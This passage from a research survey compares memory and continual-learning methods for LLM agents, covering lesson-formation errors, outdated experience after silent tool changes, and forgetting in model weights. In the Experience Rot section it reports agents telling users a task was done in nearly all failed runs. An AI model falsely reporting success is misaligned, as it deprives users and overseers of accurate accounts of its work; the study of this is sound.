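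The experiments covered three systems and ten models, though not every model ran with every system. ReasoningBank stores lessons, SkillOpt edits a skill file, and Evo-Harness builds up general strategies and specialised procedures that the harness supplies to the agent. The models were four from the Qwen3.5 family, three from Google's Gemma 4 family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

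### Repair without generalisation

On the WebArena sites, agents with ReasoningBank solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks when they retried them after an update, but most finished with a held-out score no higher than the one they started with. Some of the held-out results were:

| Model and system | Test | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | WebArena forum | 25.9% | 7.4% |
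| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | WebArena forum | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebArena shop administration | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

WebShop scores, out of 100, measure how well each purchase matched the request. The forum test had only 27 tasks, so the second row's drop from fifteen solved tasks to thirteen could be chance. The last row is a real exception to the pattern, but few other combinations improved as much.

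Zhao and colleagues found the same split in ALFWorld and Tau-squared-Bench. SkillOpt's held-out scores varied less than the other two systems' scores, probably because it tests each edit before accepting it. That test uses the grader's scores, which gave SkillOpt some protection the other systems lacked, but it still gained little.

Extending the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for three of the models did not help. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness got worse on held-out tasks as the run went on, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt stopped improving, although both could still repair some of their failures.

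The repair rates may overstate the effect of the lessons, because they include any retries that would have succeeded without a new lesson. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail it four times in a row about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Such a task could easily enter the stream, where the model could fail it again and then solve it on the retry by luck.

### Four errors in forming a lesson

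Three annotators compared a sample of failed trajectories with the lessons drawn from them. The sample covered Qwen3.5-27B with all three systems and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. The annotators found four kinds of error, often more than one in the same update.

The first is false success, in which the model credits behaviour that contributed to the failure. One agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent the first 20 on drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. In its lesson, the model described the drawer search as a success and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another. The annotators found false success in 20% to 44% of updates, depending on the model, system and environment.

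Misattribution, where the model misses the real cause or invents one, appeared in 25% to 53% of cases. For example, an agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page, listed under office products. It instead opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", listed under home and kitchen, and decided this was close enough. The model's lesson was to confirm the current page by checking its filters and navigation links. The agent had already done that, and its mistake was to accept a page with a different name.

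A model can also identify the cause of a failure but record the lesson incorrectly. In WebShop, an agent on a results page must click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search. One model identified this requirement after an error, but stored a rule that the agent must always go back from a results page, which would stop it from ever opening a product. Zhao and colleagues call this distortion, and it affected 20% to 35% of updates.

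The last error, harmful guidance, turns a bad judgment into an instruction that can cause new failures. It occurred in 23% to 43% of updates. After one failed support call, a model stored the rule that an agent should transfer a customer to a human after three failed explanations. In a later call, the customer asked which buttons to press, and the agent was about to explain when it recalled the rule and transferred the call, leaving six necessary actions undone. In another call, the agent confused the customer by telling them to look for menu items that did not exist, then cited the same rule and transferred the call. The researchers did not rerun either call without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

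GPT-5.6 Sol had lower error rates than Qwen in ten of twelve comparisons with the same system. The set-up must also have caused some of the errors, especially false success, because the model had to guess whether each attempt had worked.

### Keeping only the correct lessons

These errors are only part of the problem, because removing the bad lessons did not fix it. Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, and compared this smaller store with the full store and with no store. They tested five configurations: Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank in ALFWorld and Tau-squared-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness in those two and WebShop. The verified lessons modestly improved the repair of failed tasks in all five, but on held-out tasks the final score was no better than the no-memory baseline in four.

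Wrong lessons therefore do not fully explain the failure to generalise. The researchers read the verified lessons and found that most were still tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task. This fits the results from Continual-ARC, where nearly every stored program solved only one puzzle.

The test does not rule out other explanations. The annotators checked whether a lesson was correct, not whether any held-out task called for it. A correct lesson may also tell a model to do something it would have done anyway, or the harness may fail to retrieve it, or the agent may apply it in the wrong place.

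Misapplied lessons are common in other systems. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 184 of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson itself was wrong in only 70 of these cases. In 41 others the agent applied a valid lesson to a situation the lesson did not cover, in 45 it misused a valid lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory; agents often behave differently from one run to the next.

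### Showing a lesson only when it applies

Lessons from failure may be especially easy to misapply because they usually concern one kind of problem. For example, advice to broaden a search after several empty results helps only an agent that keeps getting empty results. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentry* that an agent with such advice always in its context has to decide at every step whether it applies, and often gets this wrong. In one of their examples, an agent with three recovery rules in its context found a product that matched the request, but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

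The first test used ACE, a system that keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context. Deleting the lessons about failures raised the average score on unseen WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. It also raised the share of steps completed on a web-browsing benchmark adapted from Mind2Web from 56.2% to 64.3%.

Their own system, Sentry, keeps the playbook out of the agent's context. It checks the agent's last few steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that the observations do not support. If it finds any, it retrieves up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered. It has no access to the benchmark's scores.

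Ji and colleagues built a playbook from 50 tasks, froze it and tested it on 50 others with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Playbook | WebShop score | Mind2Web steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Shown only after a matching failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| Shown after a matching failure and always in context | 0.296 | 59.9% |

All three versions could detect failures and prompt the agent to correct them, so the gain in the second row came from the stored lessons. Lessons about failure can therefore help with new tasks from the same benchmark, and how the agent receives them matters. The whole playbook is also much longer than five lessons, so part of the loss in the last row may come from length rather than timing.

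These lessons contain more than those in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment. Each records a problem and a repair that appeared to work, so Sentry learns from small successes within larger attempts.

### What successful attempts add

Zhao and colleagues also relaxed their own rules to see what the agents were missing. Using Qwen3.5-27B, they compared the original condition with four others. In one, the systems learned only from successes, on tasks the model had solved in all three preliminary runs. In another, they learned from both successes and failures on randomly chosen tasks. The last two conditions kept the hard tasks and the failures, but one revealed the grader's verdict and the other gave the agent ten more turns in the environment to investigate what had gone wrong.

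The grader's verdicts improved held-out scores only a little, even though they could be very detailed. For one customer-service task, the verdict listed each missing action with the correct order number and address. Extra turns also helped a little, but 20 turns were only slightly better than five. Learning from successes helped much more. It gave the best final score on all four WebArena sites and, with SkillOpt, in WebShop. Learning from a mix of successes and failures usually came second.

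Zhao and colleagues think this is because a success shows a whole sequence of actions that works, while a failure mainly shows what to avoid. Failed attempts also often end early. The agent that walked away from the statue never reached the lamp, so its trajectory contained no information about what to do there.

But the comparison varies task difficulty as well as outcome, because the successes came from tasks the model could always solve and the failures from tasks it could never solve. Lessons from easier tasks may suit an ordinary set of held-out tasks better. The researchers did not run the condition needed to separate the two explanations, in which agents learn only from the failures in an ordinary stream of tasks.

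### Keeping lessons from success and failure apart

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) presents learning from failure more favourably. It describes a memory system that keeps lessons from successes and lessons from failures in separate lists. The researchers ran the same agent with neither list, with each list alone and with both.

The agent, running on GPT-5.5, answered requests that each required several tools, and it had to find the right tools by searching a large catalogue. The researchers created four imaginary users, such as a student and a budget-conscious shopper, and gave each one 200 tasks from a mixture of subjects. After every 20 tasks, the model reflected on the trajectories and revised the lists, which could hold up to ten lessons each. The agent then had every lesson in its context for the next 20 tasks. Leaving out the first 20 for each user, when the lists were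 still empty, this gave 720 tasks per condition:

| Lessons available | Required tools found | Required calls made correctly | Share of calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

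The agent found more of the tools it needed when given lessons from failures, and made fewer wasted calls when given lessons from successes. Both differences are statistically significant. In one task that required ten pieces of evidence, the agent without memory searched once and chose tools for only a fifth of the request. With either set of lessons, it chose tools for four fifths, taking ten turns with the lessons from failures and five with the lessons from successes. It never gave a fully correct answer.

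All three kinds of memory raised the share of correct answers above the no-memory baseline, but the differences between them could be due to chance. The slight advantage of having both lists may also come from having twice as many lessons. With both lists, the tokens for each task cost more than twice as much as without memory.

The researchers then swapped the final lists of the two users whose tasks had the least in common, an office worker and an entertainment fan. Using the other user's lessons without further updates, the agent answered 75.0% of the tasks correctly, compared with 72.0% without memory and 78.0% with lessons from the same user. Some of the advice therefore carried over to different subjects, although the agent still searched for tools in the same way. The swapped lists held both kinds of lesson, so this result does not show that lessons from failure transfer on their own.

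### Why the results differ

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* defines "failure" more broadly than Zhao and colleagues did. They used whole attempts that had failed, while this study also drew lessons from individual mistakes within attempts that might succeed overall. For example, an agent that calls the wrong tool and then finds the right one leaves a record of both the mistake and its correction.

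The agent also had much better feedback. A tool returned data only if the call matched the benchmark's reference solution, and otherwise returned a failure message. The model was told to treat these responses as signs of success and failure when it reflected. It could therefore tell which of its calls matched the reference solution without seeing that solution. An agent that spends twenty steps searching drawers gets no such signal.

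Two other studies that compare the kinds of lesson help to show how much these differences matter. Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5 mini on a simulated phone with 12 apps. The agent gathered lessons from eight sets of contacts, files and calendars, then worked with two sets it had not seen. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, used Qwen3.5-27B in ALFWorld, the same model and environment as in one of Zhao and colleagues' main tests, but with ordinary practice tasks and feedback on the outcome. The percentages of new tasks solved were:

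| Study | No memory | Lessons from failures | Lessons from successes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allard and colleagues | 48.3 | 58.9 | 49.9 | 56.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | 61.2 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 96.3 |

In both studies, lessons from failures alone produced large gains on new tasks. Allard and colleagues found these lessons more useful than lessons from successes on tasks that involved searching for information, where lessons from failures ruled out approaches that did not work. The search test had only 28 tasks, each run three times, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. On tasks that required a series of actions, lessons from successes were slightly better.

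Yin and colleagues, like the dual-list study, learned from good and bad steps rather than whole attempts. They also tested each lesson before storing it, by returning to the decision it came from and comparing the model's choices with and without the lesson. If a is the action the agent originally took, the main quantity is

Δ = P(a | with the lesson) − P(a | without it).

A lesson from a good step has to make that action more likely and leave it as the model's first choice, while a lesson from a bad step has to make the action less likely or change the first choice. Both kinds must also shift the model's choices by more than a minimum amount, and most of the 2,785 candidate lessons barely changed them.

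A lesson can be correct and still have no effect on what the agent does, which may explain part of the result with verified lessons. When Yin and colleagues stored every candidate lesson without testing it, success on new tasks fell from 96.3% to 73.4%, still 12 points above the no-memory baseline. In ALFWorld, the test checks only the start of each action, which usually identifies the verb, so it cannot detect whether a lesson sends the agent to the right object.

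Feedback explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. When Allard and colleagues did not tell their agent whether its attempts had succeeded, it judged them correctly 70% of the time, and its success rate with both kinds of lesson fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, still above the baseline. When Zhao and colleagues revealed the outcomes, their agents improved only a little. The choice of tasks seems to matter more. An agent that can do part of a task produces failures that contain useful steps and a visible mistake, while an agent that always fails may never get far enough to learn what works. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion is well supported for unfamiliar tasks that an agent keeps failing, but not for every lesson from failure.

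Lessons from failure carry some risk even on ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues, who also told their system which attempts had failed, built separate memories from failed and successful runs in a Minecraft crafting game and in ScienceWorld. Lessons from the failed runs led to higher scores on new tasks. But agents with only those lessons were also more likely to fail tasks they could usually solve without memory than agents with lessons from successes or from both. They failed 9.3% of such tasks in the crafting game and 9.4% in ScienceWorld. Letting them check doubtful lessons against the original trajectory lowered those rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

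## What happens as experience piles up and tasks change

Lee and colleagues built each memory once and left it unchanged, but a deployed agent may add to its memory for months while its tools and tasks change. Supporters of stored lessons expect external memory to handle this well because a new note does not overwrite an old one. *Memento-Skills* (2026), for example, describes an agent that keeps adapting through its skill files without retraining. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that it is still difficult to learn new things without losing old ones, and that external memory only moves this difficulty from the weights to retrieval and the context.

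### How a complete store can still fail

Suppose the coding agent that fixed the invoice dates has since written 2,000 notes, and the harness still retrieves three for each task. When the agent starts work on an unfamiliar payroll program, the harness returns the three closest notes even if none of them applies. When the agent goes back to the billing program, hundreds of notes about other invoice faults may rank above the one about UTC, in which case the harness won't retrieve it. And if the company starts storing dates in local time, the UTC note becomes false, but the harness will retrieve it as readily as before because cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a note is still true.

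Crowding in memory lowered the score of Hu and colleagues' agent by ten points on a task it had practised earlier. In Continual-ARC, the harness hid most of the memory entries that matched a puzzle when that puzzle returned. To measure the harm from notes that have become false, researchers have to change the environment after the agent has learned from it.

### Tools that change without warning

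Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, did this with three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Real software has similar inconsistencies. Two published connectors for the Todoist task manager order its priority scale in opposite directions.

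The changes were silent. If an agent used the old field name, the service accepted the request and gave its usual reply but ignored the participants. The agent could discover the change by searching the current documentation or reading back the event it had just stored.

Each agent first completed a task on one version. The researchers discarded failed attempts, so the agent's experience was always correct at the time. The final task then ran on the same version or on the other one. Other agents did the final task with no earlier experience. Across six models, the success rates were:

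| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives a value's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience was very useful while it remained correct, especially when documentation was poor. After a change, agents with experience did much worse than agents without it. The 49% comes from cases in which the tool's own definition, already in the agent's context, listed the new field. One agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field was no longer listed and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done.

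Agents with experience had mostly stopped checking the documentation. They searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Beginners always searched it when it was the only source of the field names, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed.

### When the agent needs its old notes

In those tests the agent could have done the final task without its experience. The researchers therefore made another set of task pairs in which the first request contained something the second one needed. A user might say "These two people are my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Without the first task, agents succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time. The researchers kept the experience in four places:

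- the conversation itself;
- a memory file that the agent wrote, which the harness added to its instructions in a new session;
- the three entries from that file that best matched the new request;
- a skill file with a Python script that the agent had written and run, together with its notes.

Switching from current to outdated experience lowered success by 53 points in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points in the other three. In at least 95% of runs with outdated experience, the agent's first attempt still had the right content, such as the right people, but often put it in the wrong field. The same memory could therefore contain both a fact the agent needed and an instruction that made it fail, so deleting the whole memory would not have solved the problem.

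More experience made the failure worse. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten, while success with valid experience stayed between 97% and 100%. The earlier tasks were all of the same kind as the final one, and the researchers varied their number only in the conversation. The results might differ for a large, mixed store from which the harness retrieves a few notes.

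### Warnings and checks

Xu, Yin and colleagues then tried to help agents that had outdated experience in the conversation. A version number in the tool descriptions and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), lowered it to 29%. The agents followed this instruction in the first task but almost never in the final one. Two instructions worked better:

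| Added to the final task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading the documentation helped only if it contained the answer. Reading back the result helped whether or not the documentation did, but required more than twice as many model calls as doing the task with valid experience. Having the service return the stored object after every change raised success from 45% to 79%. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did not change it.

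Some models already checked their work. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and nearly always recovered, while three of the other models never read back their changes when they had complete documentation. Agents also learned to check from examples. When the researchers replaced the record of the agent's own first task with a hand-written one that included a check, success with outdated experience rose to 88%. Studies that use hand-written memories may therefore underestimate the problem.

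The experiment tests only one severe kind of change. A service that rejected the old field would have returned an error message, and a harness with its own verification step might have caught the mistake. The tasks were also short and the services artificial. Still, the result held across six models and several forms of memory, and the researchers had preregistered most of their predictions for complete documentation.

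### Streams of shifting tasks

An agent's tasks can change while its tools stay the same. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave agents 50 practice tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, without announcing the switch. After each block, they froze the agent and tested it on new tasks of every kind. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The experiment compared ReasoningBank, GEPA and *Meta-Harness* (2026). ReasoningBank retrieved the single closest memory, and GEPA rewrote a section of the prompt that the agent read on every task. Meta-Harness can change much more. *HERO* (2026) describes it as an agent that reads the code, trajectories and scores of earlier versions of a harness and writes new versions, which may differ in prompts, memory, control loop or self-checks. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a stream of text-classification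 tasks, Meta-Harness found a harness that was more accurate than ACE, the playbook system, and used less context. In the comparison with ReasoningBank and GEPA, Meta-Harness kept an edit only if it raised accuracy on validation tasks of the current kind.

If A_k is the agent's accuracy on tasks of kind k and B_k is its accuracy before any practice, the amount learned and the amount later forgotten are

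P_k = A_k(after practising k) − B_k,

F_k = max(0, A_k(after practising k) − A_k(at the end)).

Chen, Huang and colleagues also measured interference, the average drop below B_k before the agent had practised kind k at all. Averaged over four streams, the results in percentage points were:

| Method | Learned during practice | Interference plus forgetting | Gain at the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
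| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods improved the agent's average performance from start to finish. With GEPA, the agent learned the most and also lost the most, but it still finished with the largest gain. The loss column counts only drops, so chance variation inflates it. Chance could easily account for a point or two, since the unpractised agent scored between 77.1% and 79.2% on the same kind of task in different streams.

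The losses were clearest when two kinds of task looked alike but required opposite behaviour. Both came from BFCL, a benchmark of requests that an agent answers by calling software tools. In the first kind, the user left out necessary information and the agent had to ask for it. In the second, the user supplied everything and needless questions counted against the agent. The agent's gain on the first kind changed as follows:

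| Method | After practising the first kind | After then practising the second |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 |

GEPA had replaced its advice to ask questions with advice to act at once. ReasoningBank deleted nothing but still lost eight points, because it now retrieved a memory from the second kind of task for 52% of the test tasks of the first kind. The closest match to a request had an average similarity of about 0.84 whether it came from the same kind of task or the other, so no similarity threshold could have separated the two.

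Meta-Harness kept its gain in this stream mainly because its validation test rejected at least half of the proposed edits. But it failed to learn the second kind of work, finishing two points below its starting score. In a longer stream that included both kinds, it accepted an edit that overwrote, in three places, the advice about asking questions, and it lost most of a 13.8-point gain. Its validation tasks covered only the current kind of work, so they could not detect the damage to the earlier kind.

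Experience from distant domains was easier to keep. In a stream that went from ScienceWorld to BFCL to database queries, neither GEPA nor ReasoningBank forgot anything. GEPA added new sections to its prompt and left the old ones intact, and ReasoningBank never retrieved a memory from another domain once it had some from the right one. Until then, it supplied an irrelevant memory on every task. In another stream, practice on database queries lowered GEPA's score on BFCL tasks by as much as 6.8 points before the agent had seen any, because its prompt now included an instruction to explore before acting.

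Mixing old and new examples is a standard way to prevent forgetting in weight-based learning, but it did not help GEPA. When GEPA's four kinds of task arrived in random order instead of in blocks, its final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the different kinds of advice had to share limited room in one prompt.

Agents may do better if they are more selective about which experience they use. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on programming and tool use, and found that experience that helped immediately did not always keep helping. Filtering the experience before each task consistently reduced forgetting.

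### Linking each lesson to its evidence

WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, lets the agent check a lesson before using it. After each practice task, a model writes up to three lessons and a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson records when it applies and links to the summary and the full trajectory. The agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its context. Its instructions are to open the linked source if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, or if an action fails.

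In one Minecraft crafting task, two lessons disagreed about whether a procedure worked. One agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. Another agent, which had only the lessons, followed the wrong one and failed.

Lee and colleagues measured how often memory made an agent fail a task that it had solved in most of three attempts without memory. Because agents vary from run to run, they also ran the agent without memory again. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the averages over eight sets of tasks were:

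| | Score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (when run again) |
| The same lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The links were most useful when something had gone wrong. In three text-based environments, WikiTrace scored 10.4 points higher than the lessons alone when the agent opened a source because of a problem, and 3.7 points higher when it opened one although nothing had gone wrong. But WikiTrace also did better on tasks where the agent opened no source, and on those tasks the agent reported using fewer of the lessons. The instructions to question doubtful lessons may therefore explain part of the improvement.

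WikiTrace does not yet solve the problems of a growing store. It puts all its lessons into the context at the start, which becomes impractical with thousands of them. Lee and colleagues also did not change the environment between practice and testing. A link to the source only shows whether a lesson was true when the agent learned it. In Xu, Yin and colleagues' calendar, the old trajectory would have confirmed that "attendees" was the right field, so the agent would also have needed to check the current documentation or the stored event.

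### Forgetting in the weights

How much training damages a model's existing abilities depends on the method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning, here on correct answers from a larger model, with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on others, including mathematics and safety tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results in percentage points were:

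| Training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning attempts the model itself produces during training. Fine-tuning on correct answers collected from the model only once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, ordinary fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. They conclude that an agent's own experience is safer to train on than experience from other agents, so systems that train a small model on a stronger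 model's trajectories may risk more forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result with Qwen 2.5 3B and a robot model. They found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and the sum runs over possible answers y to a question x. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives them 90% and 10% of the time. If training examples happen to use the second answer and reverse these proportions, the measure is 1.76. If training changes them only to 80% and 20%, it is 0.04. Reinforcement learning rewards either answer, so it has no reason to push the model toward the unfamiliar one.

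This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing choices, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. But the relationship did not always hold in experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues.

Both studies mostly trained a model on one new task. *RL Forgets!* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, the model's average accuracy was 62.8% when measured just after it learned each task and 40.3% after all five. With GSPO, the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods tested, the figures were 70.1% and 55.9%, so the model forgot less but still forgot a lot. The paper's own method,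 which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, raised the final average to 67.3%. Forgetting can also happen within a single training run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model loses some of its earlier successful behaviour during training, and that replaying old successes reduces this loss.

Long sequences can be far more damaging. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, fine-tuned models on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without keeping the old examples. Afterward, a model trained in the ordinary way answered only 1.2% of all the questions correctly. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%, and the best combination to 34.9%. That combination had the model generate practice examples resembling earlier tasks,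 kept its predictions close to those of its previous version and protected important weights. It also trained a new adapter for each task and then merged it into the model. The test measured memorised answers, including random pairs of symbols, so it provides little evidence about whether general habits would disappear as quickly.

Replay is more effective when developers can keep some old material. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points (a backward transfer of −13.9). Replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks, with a replay budget of 10%, reduced the drop to 0.7 points. An agent that learns through its weights may therefore also need an external store of old tasks.

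*Route to Remember* (2026) compared training with retrieval as an agent went through more sessions. Training was better for recent facts, but retrieval overtook it after about twenty sessions. Retrieval's score fell only from 47.8 to 40.1, because the search found old and new facts equally well. The paper suggests training on recent sessions and leaving older ones to retrieval. This is almost the reverse of complementary learning systems, in which the fast store holds the recent episodes.

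### Detecting, correcting and deleting a bad lesson

A developer can read a stored lesson, and the harness can log which lessons were in the context when an agent failed. This makes a fault much easier to trace, but not necessarily easy to notice, because a false note can look reasonable and the agents in *Experience Rot* almost always reported success when they failed. When lessons are trained into the model's weights instead, developers have to test the model on its old tasks, and they may miss the loss of an ability they didn't think to test. *Route to Remember* found that a trained model kept answering confidently after it had forgotten the relevant facts.

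Someone can correct a memory store by editing a sentence, and the change takes effect the next time the agent reads it. They may have to find and edit several copies, since an outdated field name can appear in a note, a script and an old conversation. Developers usually have to retrain the model to correct a fact in its weights. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated edits to a model weakened previous edits and damaged other abilities. Replay, the usual protection against forgetting, can also undo a correction. In *Route to Remember*, replaying old answers helped the model retain older facts but also retaught it outdated values.

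External memory's clearest advantage over model weights is that information is easier to delete from it. A developer can remove a user's birthday from a file, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out that even finding it in the weights is hard. Waiting for the model to forget isn't reliable either, since Chen, Razin and colleagues cite evidence that a little retraining can bring forgotten abilities back. However, if other lessons were drawn from an entry in external memory, they can retain its information after the entry is deleted. Links like WikiTrace's would help a developer find those lessons.

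Separate adapters are a partial solution for weight-based learning. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* notes that developers can add, remove or replace them without changing the original model. With Kansal and colleagues' Self-Direction, for example, a developer could delete the adapter for one failure and keep the others. Zhang and colleagues' best method for retaining many tasks lacks this advantage because it merges each adapter into the model before training the next.

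## Whether stronger models make stored lessons enough

Inspecting and editing an agent's notes is of limited use if the model writes poor notes or doesn't read the good ones. Many of the failures described so far happened in one of these ways. If they come from the weaknesses of particular models, stored lessons should become more useful as models improve, and should eventually help with unfamiliar tasks too. But if external memory is itself limited, a better model will keep better notes but gain little from them outside the tasks they describe.

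### CL-Bench: tasks with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces CL-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much leading models improve through experience. It covers six kinds of work, including fixing software, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each is a series of problems that share a hidden structure a model could not know from its training, such as a poker opponent's habits.

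In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews. The researchers disguise the names of tables and columns, and they store prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0, so an agent that remembers what the columns mean scores higher. After question 20, the researchers change the database so that some of what the agent has learned becomes false. For example, they add a column of updated prices but leave the old column in place.

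Each agent also attempts every problem without its earlier experience. If R₀ is its average score without experience, R its average with experience and R_max the highest possible average, the normalized gain is

G = (R − R₀) / (R_max − R₀).

An agent that scores 0.6 without experience and 0.8 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.5, or 50%.

The main comparison was between two ways of keeping experience. In one, the whole history stayed in the model's context. In the other, the model kept a page of notes and updated it as it worked. The average gains across the six kinds of work were:

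| Model | Whole history in context | Model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The history did beat notes for two of the three models, and it beat the playbook system ACE, which gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 at more than three times the cost. But Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, the same as the full history. Keeping the full history is also practical only for short series of problems. The longest series in CL-Bench has 120, far fewer than an agent might handle in months of work.

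The more capable models did not gain more. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, by more than the margin of error. Opus 4.7 also gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. Skill at a task therefore seems partly separate from the ability to learn from it.

CL-Bench mostly tests agents on work in a setting they have already seen, because the problems in a series share a database, a codebase or an opponent. Two parts require a more general lesson. In the software part, the agent fixes nine faults in one repository and then ten in another, where only general debugging habits still apply. In the medical part, it reads five studies of an invented disease, each with different column names and a biased sample of patients, and has to find the risk factors they have in common. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the largest overall gain but improved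 very little on either of these parts. No system that Asawa and colleagues tested found the common risk factors. However, the agents in the medical part never learned their scores, so they had little feedback to show that a theory was wrong.

### From untested guesses to checked rules

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) later compared several generations of Claude models on the database task. Each question began in a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After answering, the model saw the correct answer and could write a note for later questions.

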